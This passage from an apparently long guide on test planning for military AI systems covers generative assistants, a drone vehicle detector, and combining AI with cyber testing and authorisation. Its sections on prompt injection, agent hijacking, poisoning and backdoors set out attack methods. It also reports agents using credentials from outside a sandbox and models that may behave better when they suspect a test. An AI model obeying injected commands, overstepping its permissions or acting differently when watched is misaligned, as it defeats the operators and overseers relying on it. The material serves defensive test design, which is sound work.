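The operational test manual for AI, 5000.101, leaves out generative AI, but the armed forces already use generative models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Staff reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control software. The Pentagon also offers commercial models for more general work through its GenAI.mil portal, which had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). As a result, detailed AI test rules apply to a model that flags trucks for an analyst but not to a generative model that helps to choose targets.

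The exclusion apparently still stood in July 2026, and other Pentagon guidance only partly fills the gap. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (since renamed the Super Intelligence Office), announced 33 extra tools for generative AI and a guide to deciding whether a task needs it. The toolkit is a technical resource and does not set test requirements. An undated web page from the research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), says that formally approved policy on developmental test of AI is "not yet available".

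ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures, by June 1, 2027. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. A system with fewer than 500 users a year does not count as major, so the drone unit's assistant might never qualify. A companion provision, ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for AI. A programme should look for that policy before planning its cyber tests.

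Despite the exclusion, the general instruction on operational test and the cyber test manual still apply to generative systems. The Department of Defense manual that excludes these systems is still a useful checklist for testing them. It requires event plans to allow for hallucinations (invented or unfaithful output), which are a fault of generative models.

However, testers will have little time. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) called for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" and set up a board that can waive requirements not written in law. The board could presumably waive parts of a manual but not the assessments that Congress ordered. The department argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Kane and Chaudhry reply that operators will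 learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped its failures, and will then bypass it. Both sides have a point, and a test that evaluators can rerun in days would address much of what worries each. Preparing such a test takes longer. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work.

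### What changes for the test planner

| Difference from the detector | Test for the assistant | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended answers** | Experts score answers to new questions, some with no answer in the files | AI team |
| **Instructions hidden in retrieved text** | Plant harmless commands in messages and count how often the assistant carries them out | Both teams |
| **Credentials and the power to act** | Log the assistant's actions on a network with decoy accounts, then let a human attacker use its login | Both teams |
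| **Weights and training data out of reach** | Compare scores on published and newly written questions of equal difficulty | AI team; cyber team checks the hosting |
| **Updates by the supplier** | Rerun fixed questions and compare the two versions answer by answer | AI team; cyber team checks that no update arrives unannounced |
| **Withdrawal of the model** | Cut off the model without warning during an exercise | Both teams, with operational testers |

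### Answers with no single right version

The detector can be scored on whether it finds a truck, but two good summaries of the same messages may have almost no sentences in common. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) recommends a jury of subject experts for tasks like summarising. For the drone, three experienced analysts could check each statement in a draft report against the source messages and list anything important that the draft omits. The analysts should not know whether a person or the model wrote the report.

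The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which can teach the models to agree with the user. O'Brien therefore suggests including questions that contain a false assumption, questions whose correct answer is "no", and questions that cannot be answered from the files. An analyst might ask which bridge the fourth truck crossed when the messages mention only three trucks. A good assistant would point out the mistake. If it invented answers to 6 of 60 unanswerable questions, the measured rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%.

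Testers should also ask each question several times, because the same input can produce different outputs. Each attempt needs a new session, or earlier text may influence later answers. Differences in wording between answers don't matter if every answer is acceptable. But asking 60 questions ten times each does not give 600 independent trials, because answers to the same question are correlated, much as 300 frames of one truck are.

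It is tempting to save the experts' time by using another language model as the judge. O'Brien warns that the score then depends on the judge's errors as well as the assistant's. If p is the share of answers that are really acceptable, the measured score is:

score = p × (share of good answers the judge passes) + (1 − p) × (share of bad answers the judge passes)

Suppose 70% of the assistant's answers are acceptable, and the judge passes 95% of good answers but also 40% of bad ones, because the bad ones are fluent and confident. The assistant's score is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 78.5%, so it passes a 75% threshold that it should have failed. Experts can score a sample of answers to measure the judge's two rates and correct the score, but they need to repeat this for each kind of task.

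Kane and Chaudhry expect articulate output with precise coordinates to encourage analysts to defer to it too much. Operational testers can measure this by planting known errors in drafts and recording how many the analysts catch. If 10% of drafts contained a serious error and analysts caught 60% of these errors, 4% of reports would still go out with one.

Published error rates are a poor substitute for these tests. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and a programme could learn little about its own assistant from such a wide range.

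### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text, so a sentence in a retrieved message can act as a command. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, an opponent might send a message on an open channel that the unit monitors, telling any AI system to leave vehicles near the northern bridge out of its reports. The opponent would not need access to the unit's network.

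For a joint test, the cyber team lists the sources that an outsider could write to and checks whether hidden text survives the filters. The AI team then prepares pairs of messages that are identical except that one contains a harmless planted command, such as to add a certain word to the report. The main measure is how often the assistant carries out the command. In a closed copy of the system, testers should also try commands that would affect the mission and record whether the analyst notices.

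O'Brien's list of test conditions includes "poison" documents and documents with misinformation. A planner also has to make sure that some of them contain commands, because an assistant could correctly reject a false report about the bridge and still follow a command to delete a true one.

The attacks must suit the model under test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes attacks by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that red teamers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. When the researchers repeated attacks up to 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks were evidently much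 harder to hijack than others. Although the model is long out of date, the results still show that a single round of standard attacks can greatly understate the risk.

Even a low success rate may be too high when attempts take little effort. At 0.1% per message, an opponent who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. Ruling out such a rate would take thousands of trials with no successful attack, and those trials would cover only the attacks that testers thought of. A programme should therefore assume that some injections will work and limit what the assistant can do afterwards.

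### Agents that can act

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing text. The assistant becomes an agent when it can order a flight. The Department of War strategy includes a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

An agent can misuse its access without any attacker. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a program. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

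The testers had made it easier than usual to get out, so these figures are not field failure rates. But 3.1% would still be serious in a system that met such situations often. Over 20 independent situations, the chance of at least one breach would be 47%. The drop from 39% also shows that a result for one version may be a poor predictor of the next version's result.

The drone programme can copy the basic design. Testers put the assistant on a closed copy of the unit's network, give it ordinary tasks, and leave decoy logins and restricted files within reach. Some tasks should be impossible without breaking a rule, because an agent that can finish its work legitimately has less reason to break one. Testers use the log to count how often the assistant exceeds its permissions. The AI team then repeats the tasks with planted commands to measure the rate under attack separately from the ordinary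 rate.

Cyber testers can also examine the same risk by giving a human attacker the assistant's login and seeing how much damage they can do. This test does not depend on the model's behaviour. If the login can only request a flight, and separate software requires an analyst's approval before the drone takes off, then a hijacked assistant can waste the analyst's time but cannot launch the drone. Ordinary cyber testing can check that approval step far more thoroughly than anyone can test the model. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists human authorisation for consequential actions among its policy options for AI cyber-defence tools, along with more research on managing agents' identities. Approval is only useful if analysts consider each request, so operational testers should slip in some requests that a careful analyst would refuse.

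### Weights and training data the tester cannot inspect

A commercial supplier may refuse to give testers the training data or the model's weights (its trained parameters). Testers then cannot check whether their independent test questions were in the training data, and they cannot attack a full copy of the model, as the AI team did with the detector.

O'Brien recommends that evaluators write their own questions, since public benchmarks can leak into training data. The programme can estimate the effect by giving the assistant 200 published questions and 200 new ones that experts have judged equally difficult. If it answers 90% of the published questions correctly and 75% of the new ones, the programme should rely on the lower figure and suspect leakage. The new questions will also leak if the supplier keeps the text customers submit and trains on it. The cyber team should therefore find out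 where the model runs, who can read the questions, and what the supplier stores.

A backdoor is harder to deal with because testers who cannot see the training text cannot search it for planted documents. As with prompt injection, restricting the assistant's permissions is a more dependable protection.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a programme can run these models on its own computers. This fixes the version and gives testers white-box access, though the training data may remain secret. Such a model may also be less capable than one whose weights are unpublished, and the programme would have to compare the two on its own tasks.

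### Updates and withdrawal

A supplier can change a hosted model on its own schedule. An update may remove a serious fault, as the sandbox figures suggest, so refusing all updates is not a safe policy. But average scores can hide new faults that an update introduces. Suppose the old version gave acceptable answers to 180 of 200 fixed questions and the new one to 182. The new version could have corrected 14 failures and introduced 12. If several of the 12 concerned the positions of friendly forces, the update would make the model worse for the mission. Comparing the versions question by question shows the new failures and which areas need a fuller retest after the update.

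A supplier's model may also become unavailable. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for following no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Customers could hardly have predicted the withdrawal from the models' test results.

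A week earlier, President Trump had signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that it bars suppliers from disabling systems that troops depend on. But the ban does not protect against a withdrawal ordered by the government itself. The Pentagon can also cut off a supplier. The law professor Rozenshtein noted that the Pentagon had separately blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting the decision in court.

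Cyber testers routinely study attacks that shut a system down. A withdrawal has the same effect without an attacker, and it can last much longer. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is only 5% of a year but half of the 38-day campaign that Kane and Chaudhry describe. Average availability over a year would therefore hide the loss that matters most to a commander.

The drone programme can test this in an exercise by cutting off the model while analysts are busy. Testers record how long the unit takes to notice, how long it takes to switch to the fallback, and how many vehicles it then reports in time. The fallback might be a second supplier's model, simple search software or manual work. Testers need to run all the tests above on a second model too, because commands and permissions that are safe with one model may not be safe with another. Analysts need to practise manual work, and the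 exercise should last long enough to show whether they can keep up for days. The Department of Defense manual calls for the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem. With a hosted model, the programme needs to confirm that the earlier version will still be available.

### Models that recognise tests

Help Net Security also reported that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic thinks this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a failure in the test is still good evidence of a fault, but the failure rate may be lower than in the field. More trials of the same kind will not correct that error.

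Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using recorded messages from real exercises, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant traffic, and by mixing test tasks into a normal day's work. If the model's written reasoning is available, they can compare runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it does not. If the model fails more often in the runs that don't mention a test, the overall failure rate may understate how often it would fail in real use. Equal rates would be only mildly reassuring, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

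### What official evaluators can supply

Government evaluators can do some work that a single programme lacks the resources to do. In July 2026, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes it as providing exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers have not seen those data, leakage should affect the scores less than it affects scores on public benchmarks. A programme could use the scores to choose two or three candidate models and decide where to test hardest.

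A separate executive order of June 2026 provides for a government benchmark of models' cyber capability. Just Security called it a sturdy foundation for reviewing advanced models but criticised the order for making the review voluntary. Lawfare noted when the order appeared that it places the review with the national security agencies rather than the civilian standards office that had previously run the government's evaluations. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

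A cyber capability score measures how well a model can find or exploit weaknesses in other systems. It is weak evidence of whether someone can hijack the model itself, so a programme could easily misread it. A high score is still relevant to the drone's assistant, because a more capable agent could do more damage if an opponent took control of it. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive cyber capabilities, so scores from different evaluators may not be comparable.

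Official results may eventually count towards a programme's own obligations, because the framework due in June 2027 must include procedures for the Pentagon to use assessments by other federal agencies. But an outside evaluator tests the model without the unit's messages, permissions or analysts. Before relying on a result, the programme should ask which version the evaluator tested, with what settings and tools, and whether the supplier has changed the model since.

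## Writing AI and cyber testing into one plan

The drone programme now has more tests than it can easily run. Winter flights, tests with patterned covers, checks on the training data and attacks on the ground station need the same few aircraft, analysts and weeks. The test plan specifies which tests go ahead, who runs them and which decision each one informs.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the mission, the system, the test team and the handling of data. The second contains the integrated decision support key, the schedule and the events, and the third lists equipment, people and money. No part is reserved for AI or cyber, so each programme has to decide where that material goes.

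### The eleven required inputs

The Department of Defense's AI manual, 5000.101, requires eleven inputs to the plan. The right-hand column compares them with what the Department of War's cyber manual requires of the same plan.

| Purpose | AI input | Cyber counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | A risk-based decision on how much to test, and a mission-based risk assessment | Yes: a cyber risk assessment, with resources to test its findings |
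| **Data and model** | Data cards | Partly: the cards cover security practices, which cyber testers can check |
| | A process for building and maintaining the test datasets | None |
| | Model cards | None |
| **Measurement** | Model metrics, such as accuracy, precision and recall | Partly: cyber requirements must be measurable, but the measures differ |
| | Simulations, and a strategy for validating them | Yes: cyber testers also use simulations and test ranges |
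| **People and safety** | A strategy for evaluating how people and the AI work together | None |
| | Alignment with the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI | None |
| | A safety evaluation of functions that depend on AI | Partly: cyber requirements must trace to safety-critical functions |
| **After fielding** | Metrics to measure again as the system and threat change | Yes: regression tests, and plans that respond to new threats |
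| | A monitoring plan for changes that may require new tests | Yes: continuing security checks |

Four of the eleven have no cyber counterpart, so a programme that adapts an old cyber plan will probably leave them out. One of the ethical principles, "governable", can be tested because it means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Testers could disable the drone's detector without warning and time how long the analyst takes to notice.

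The drone's plan should use precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of vehicles that the model flags). Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when vehicles are rare. If only 1% of video frames contain a vehicle, a model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

For cyber, the plan must describe how the programme will track vulnerabilities and deficiencies until it has dealt with them, and this requirement is worth extending to AI. The programme can easily forget the snow problem if it appears only in a test report, but entering it in the same database as an unpatched server creates a record that someone must close.

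### What each event plan must add

An event plan has to specify which model and which data the testers use. Under the Department of Defense manual, it must state when, how and how often the developer trains the model, and whether any training happens during the event. Suppose the contractor retrains the drone's model halfway through 60 passes. If the first version finds 24 of 30 vehicles (80%) and the second finds 28 of 30 (93%), the combined rate of 87% is not accurate for either version.

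The event plan must also separate real from synthetic data. If a model finds 152 of 160 vehicles in computer-generated snow but only 28 of 40 in real snow, its overall score is 90%, but the score that matters to the unit is the 70% on real snow.

The plan must also explain how the training data relate to the test data, how performance has changed since earlier tests, and which conditions could push the system outside its expected limits. It also covers the test infrastructure and any simulations. Where relevant, it applies the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which would not cover the unarmed drone.

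Cyber event plans include the attack techniques, the defenders' expected responses and how freely the testers may move through the system. The Department of War manual also forbids planners from excluding a component because they know it will fail. A combined plan should apply the same rule to the AI model, because a contractor who knows that the detector performs badly in snow has a reason to want the winter flights cancelled.

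### How risk sets the amount of testing

For each decision, planners have to assess how much independent testing the programme needs and how much it can rely on earlier results. The Department of Defense's manual on test plans calls this a risk-based level of test assessment. The manual lists nine example factors, including the system's complexity, the realism of the test environment, the adequacy of the contractor's tests and the sensitivity to failure, but doesn't weight them, so two competent teams could reach different answers.

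The programme can estimate how many test passes it needs for a given level of confidence. Suppose the unit must report 85% of vehicles in snow, and it reports the vehicle in 54 of 60 passes. The estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. At the same success rate, the programme would need about 200 independent passes to raise the lower limit to 85%. It might reasonably accept 60 passes before lending a few drones to one unit, but require 200 before buying them for the whole army.

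Planners can use a framework from Virginia Tech to decide where to focus their effort. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) arranges testing in four levels, each dependent on the ones below. For the drone, the first level is the conventional system, such as the airframe, camera and radio. The second is the learning component, which is the detector, and the third is the detector's integration with the other equipment and the analyst. The fourth is the test schedule, which depends on how often the model or its surroundings change.

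They also sort risks by where they arise: in the data, in the model or in its use. The drone's missing winter footage is a data risk, and an analyst who stops watching unflagged video is a risk in use. A planner can go through the data, model, integration, use and schedule in turn and ask what is new in each. If the contractor puts a proven detector on a new aircraft, most of the extra testing belongs in integration, whereas a new detector on an old aircraft calls for more testing of the data and model.

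The schedule matters because even a thorough test covers only the version tested. Lanus and colleagues match a single test to a system that never changes, periodic tests to one with periodic updates, and near-continuous tests to one that learns while in use. Faults can go undetected when updates come more often than tests. With monthly updates and quarterly tests, two of every three versions would go into use untested.

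The framework is a recommendation, illustrated with electronic warfare systems that learn. It is useful for finding gaps in a plan, but it does not specify how many trials to run, so the programme still has to work out figures such as the 60 or 200 passes itself.

### Who must be in the room

The programme manager has to set up the cyber working group before the first request for proposals or any contractual commitment. The membership chart that Standard reproduces from the cyber guidebook has more than 20 entries, but none for AI or data. They include testers, the security control assessor, system engineers, developers, operators, maintainers, intelligence staff, cyber defenders and statisticians.

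The Department of War manual calls for AI experts in this group only "as appropriate". The Department of Defense manual requires the integrated test team to include experts in AI, learning models and the related data. A programme could satisfy both rules even if its AI experts never attended the meetings where the cyber group mapped the attack surface. The group's charter should therefore also name at least an independent machine-learning tester and someone who knows how the contractor collected and labelled the footage.

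Adding them creates a secrecy problem, because the contractor's developers are also in the group and must not see the independent test dataset. Even discussing which winter scenes it contains could help the developers tune the model. The government testers should choose those scenes in a separate session with the trusted agent, who looks after the test data.

The group also needs a way to turn what each member knows into entries in the plan. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) proposes checklists that the test lead completes with the programme manager and other experts. One item is whether the system's hardware limits are defined. If they are, the plan should include tests up to those limits. For the drone, this would prompt someone to ask how hot the onboard computer can get before it starts skipping frames.

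### What the contract must secure

An early version of the test plan has to go into the request for proposals, because its requirements affect the contractor's price. The AI, cyber and test-plan manuals each list things the contract should cover. For the drone, the combined list would be roughly as follows.

| Secure before award | What testers could not do without it |
|---|---|
| Training and validation footage, labels and data cards, with the right to use them | Find the winter gap, or check for overlap with the test footage |
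| The model's architecture and trained parameters, in the form that runs on the drone | Design strong disguises, or test the compressed version |
| The training method and its settings | Retrain a copy with harmless planted images |
| The contractor's test plans before testing, then the results, with the right to observe | Judge which earlier results to reuse |
| Access to the development environment and version records | Confirm which model and data produced a result |
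| Interface documents and software emulators | Rehearse on the ground before flying |
| Retests of new versions, and repair of failures at an agreed price | Check a repair without negotiating a new contract |

The last row needs careful wording. The Department of War manual calls for contract terms on regression testing, the contractor's duty to fix problems if the government rejects the system, and test evidence that the fixes work. These terms are about cyber testing, so a contractor could argue that a model's failure to detect vehicles in snow is neither a vulnerability nor a cyber deficiency. The contract should state that failure to meet a model performance threshold triggers the same duties.

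If a supplier refuses some of this access, the programme should find out before it awards the contract, while it can still choose another supplier or budget for more testing from the outside.

### A one-page plan for the drone

The thresholds in this example are invented. A real plan would add dates, costs and the number of trials, and refer to the event plans for detail.

| Risk | Cause | Test | Dataset or team | Measure | Threshold | Decision served |
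|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles missed in snow** | No winter footage in training | Flights over vehicles in snow | Independent winter footage; AI and operational testers | Vehicles the unit reports | At least 85% | Winter use |
| **Marked vehicles ignored** | Planted training images | Try to plant harmless images, then retrain a copy | Copy of the training data; both teams | Planted batches that reach training unnoticed | None | Acceptance of retrained models |
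| **Disguised vehicles missed** | Patterned covers or ordinary camouflage | Flights with plain and patterned covers | Captured drone; both teams and analysts | Disguised vehicles the unit reports | At least 85% | Full purchase |
| **Wrong model on the aircraft** | Replaced file or badly trained update | Update rehearsal | Fixed test clips; both teams and a technician | Bad versions loaded | None | Permission to update in the field |
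| **Flags lost or late** | Attack on the radio link | Attack the link after clean flights | Cyber team and analysts | Flags that arrive within 30 seconds | At least 95% | Authorisation |
| **Reports altered** | Stolen login at the ground station | Attack a closed copy of the station | Cyber team; no AI dataset | Altered reports that nobody detects | None | Authorisation |
| **Unflagged vehicles overlooked** | Analyst relies too much on flags | Exercise using video with known model misses | Recorded footage; operational testers | Unflagged vehicles the analyst spots | At least 50% | Number of analysts per unit |

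The last column is the best way to judge whether a row belongs in the plan. If no result could change the decision, the programme can drop the test. The column also shows what a delay would hold up. If no snow falls this year, the programme can still buy the drone for summer use but can't approve it for winter.

Each threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. If the threshold is "at least 85%", the plan should state whether the estimate or the lower confidence limit must reach that figure, because 54 reports out of 60 would pass on the estimate but fail on the lower limit. For rows with a threshold of "none", the plan should state how many attempts are required and how varied they must be, or a programme could pass by trying once.

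### One event to share and one to keep apart

The update rehearsal covers both kinds of risk. A technician follows the normal procedure to load 15 updates, without knowing which are sound. Five are good. In another five, the cyber team has replaced the model file. The last five are genuine files from the contractor, but the AI team has arranged for some of the training labels to be wrong.

Suppose a digital signature check, which confirms that a file came from the contractor unchanged, stops all five replaced files but none of the five badly trained models, because their signatures are valid. The technician then runs each remaining model on the fixed test clips, which catch four of the five bad ones. The fifth reaches the aircraft, so the system fails the test, although the cyber team alone would have reported that the update route was secure.

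The event tests the procedure but cannot give a reliable failure rate. Even if the five attacks were independent trials, stopping all of them would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The cyber team would learn more by trying five different attacks than by repeating one.

The winter flights should start without any cyber attack. Suppose the drone makes 60 passes over vehicles in snow and the model flags a vehicle on 42 of them, or 70%. If the cyber team is blocking a third of the flags during these flights, only 28 reach the ground station. Testers who count them there would put the model's detection rate at 47%. The contractor might then spend months retraining the model, although 14 of the 32 missing flags were lost on the radio link.

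A log on the aircraft would reveal this mistake. But if the attack corrupted the video before the model received it, the log would not show how the model would have handled clean video. Under the Department of War manual, the cyber team must establish a baseline of the system's performance before it begins testing, and planners who combine cyber with other tests are to consider the effect on the other objectives.

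AI and cyber testing also need to be combined at some point. The Department of Defense's manual on test plans requires the mission-based risk assessment to consider the combined effects of threats, and an opponent may well attack the link during a snowstorm. The programme can fly the clean passes first and then repeat them under attack in similar snow. The clean passes give the model's own detection rate, and the difference between the two sets gives the effect of the attack.

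### Three ways to arrange the plan

A programme could put its AI tests in a separate annex. Specialists could then write and update the material, and the four inputs with no cyber counterpart would have an obvious place. But the people who control the schedule and budget may not read the annex. Tests for poisoning could also end up in both the AI and cyber annexes, or in neither, because each team can reasonably assume that the other is covering them.

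Pentagon guidance already shows some of these weaknesses. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting system through the rules for software programmes. It finds explicit guidance on testing AI, but the specific expectations are in supplementary documents and only partly integrated into the core testing rules. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental test of AI leaves AI-specific cyber risks to version 3 of the cyber guidebook, which leaves AI to an online appendix that does not turn up in searches.

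The second arrangement puts the AI items inside the cyber annex. This is probably the quickest way to start, because the cyber group already has a charter, test ranges and a system for tracking faults. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that AI systems are software, so methods for evaluating them must be part of established software testing. But software testing also covers reliability, so the argument supports putting AI in the main plan at least as well as putting it in the cyber annex.

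The cyber annex is a poor place to cover AI failures that involve no attacker, because the cyber manual's AI checklist lists only attacks. A team using only this list would test for planted images but not for snow. Putting AI testing in the cyber annex suits a programme where the model has little effect on the mission and tampering is the main concern.

In the third arrangement, the main plan has one list of risks, ranked by their effect on the mission, like the table for the drone. This makes it easier to compare fixes and share test events, and it fits the official rules best. The Department of Defense's manual on test plans calls for a mission-based risk assessment that covers climate and terrain as well as threats unique to AI components, so snow and planted images both belong in it. The manual illustrates the process with STPA, the hazard analysis method.

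Research on this kind of combined planning is at an early stage. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), also from Virginia Tech, provides a method for planning tests of both resilience and cyber survivability, including a classification of the disturbances that can affect an AI-enabled system. It demonstrates the method on a simulated group of agents crossing a minefield in poor visibility, but leaves work with cyber testers on modelling attacks to future research. The demonstration therefore supports the method for natural disturbances more than for natural disturbances and cyberattacks together.

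A single list can become too long to use, and a short row can hide technical detail that the testers need. An entry that describes a serious cyber weakness may also be too sensitive to show the data engineers who have to fix the snow problem. Ranking can push risks that are hard to score off the list.

For a system like the drone, the best choice is to put a single list of AI and cyber risks in the main plan and describe the methods in separate AI and cyber annexes. Each row should have one owner, even when both teams do the work. Sensitive details can stay in a restricted annex. Planners should use the list to allocate money and time, so that these decisions don't depend on whether a senior official reads an annex.

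### The cost in time

Programme managers may object that a combined plan for AI and cyber testing takes too long, especially when the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days. They would be partly right, because a combined plan needs more people at the first meetings, and AI testing adds work that a cyber plan alone would not include. There seem to be no published figures on whether combined planning saves more time than it takes.

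Much of the cost comes from the AI tests, which a programme would need with or without a combined plan. Combining the plans can reduce some of that cost. For example, both teams use the same aircraft, vehicles and analysts for the drone's disguise flights. The risk-based assessment also lets planners reuse sound contractor results and do little testing where failure would not matter. The Department of Defense manual requires repeated tests to be automated as much as possible, so the programme can prepare its fixed clips and scoring software once and run them on every new version.

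The objection is strongest against joint events that depend on two scarce resources. The Department of War manual warns that cyber test teams are in short supply and high demand. If the winter flights had to wait for one of these teams, they could miss the snow and slip by a year. The AI team should fly when it snows and let the cyber team attack the radio link later, even if that postpones the combined test to the following winter.

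## The decision to field: authorisation, assurance cases and independent oversight

Testers send their results on the drone to officials who may not have watched any of the flights. The authorising official and the acquisition official, who decides whether to buy the drone, have good reason to concentrate on different evidence. Both could therefore be told about the model's misses in snow without either taking responsibility for them.

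### Authorising the system but not the model

The Department of Defense's July 2025 tailoring guide divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer is the hardware and software that runs the model, controls access to it and monitors for intrusions. This layer needs an authorisation to operate. The model, which the guide defines as an algorithm and a dataset, instead goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, which the department uses for technology below the level of a whole system.

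For the drone, the programme would take the onboard computer, radio and ground station through the full Risk Management Framework. Meanwhile, a cyber team would check the integrity of the model's files, review its code, examine its suppliers and list its software components. The programme would add these results to the infrastructure's package, along with the model's origin, training background and test results. A security assessor would review the whole package, and the authorising official would make one decision on it.

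The split saves work because the contractor can replace the model without the programme having to reauthorise the computer each time, although the authorising official can still require this. The guide also requires the team to retest the model after administrators fix a serious security flaw in the infrastructure, in case the fix has changed how the model runs. For example, a security patch on the drone might slow the onboard computer enough to make it skip frames.

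The guide sets no minimum for the cyber evidence and says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer". Before testing starts, the programme should therefore agree with the authorising official on what evidence the package must contain.

### What the control mapping covers

An appendix to the guide lists recommended security controls for each stage of a system's life and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The table gives a few of the design and development controls, with invented examples for the drone.

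| Control | Infrastructure | Model | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical access control** | Yes | | Lock the room that holds the training computers |
| **Management of cryptographic keys** | Yes | | Protect the key that signs model updates |
| **Provenance** | | Yes | Record the source of each batch of footage |
| **Threat modelling** | | Yes | Work out how an opponent could attack the detector |
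| **Penetration testing** | Yes | Yes | Try to get into the training store and change the model |
| **Output filtering** | Yes | Yes | Reject a flag whose location is outside the picture |

The mapping helps divide work between cyber specialists and data engineers, but it is a much weaker guide to which control addresses which threat. It lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evasion, model theft and access to the physical environment. It then gives one set of protections for all of them: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. None of these stops a patterned cover, so a programme could apply every recommended control and still have no evidence about evasion. Testers should treat the appendix as a starting point, which is how the guide describes it.

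### Who accepts the risk of a poor model

The guide does not make authorising officials responsible for the model's performance, yet under it they still assess and authorise "mission risk". These statements are hard to reconcile, since a drone that misses vehicles puts its mission at risk. An official could reasonably read the winter results, find no cyber problem in them and sign the authorisation.

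For performance standards, the guide refers readers to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit and the services' own rules. In practice, the risk passes first to the official who makes the acquisition decision, on advice from the programme manager and the operational testers. It then passes to the commander who uses the drone. None of them necessarily signs a statement accepting the risk.

The rule is clearer in system safety. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it, and a user representative must agree to the most serious risks. But the standard covers death, injury and damage to equipment or the environment, and a missed vehicle does not automatically count as any of these.

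The simplest remedy is for the test plan to name the official who must accept each risk. If the unit reports only 70% of vehicles in snow, for example, the acquisition official could accept the drone for summer use only and sign for that restriction. The authorising official would sign for the radio link. Without names, each official could believe the other had accepted the winter risk.

### What the new Construct changes

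The Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to the Risk Management Framework. It criticised the older framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, which gave officials only a snapshot of a system's security. The Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system is deployed, and officials follow its security on dashboards so that its authorisation stays current.

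For the drone, this should help with problems that monitoring software can detect, such as an unpatched ground station or a login from an unusual place. It would do little about errors caused by snow, because a security dashboard cannot detect that the model has missed a vehicle.

The announcement does not mention AI models. The tailoring guide came out two months earlier and follows the older framework, so it is unclear whether Assess Only will continue in its present form. At that time, the Pentagon's AI and information offices were still planning to write criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems.

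A unit might also use the drone before it has been fully validated, because systems reach initial operating capability in the build phase, while comprehensive validation follows in the test phase, before full operating capability. The cyber test manual limits this risk by requiring developmental testing before any authorisation.

The Construct also encourages officials to reuse one system's assessment for another. This works well for encryption, which does the same job everywhere, but less well for the drone's detector, which might perform well in northern Europe and badly in a desert. The tailoring guide is therefore right to call for a review of the test evidence against each new use.

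### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades, including in the nuclear and railway industries.

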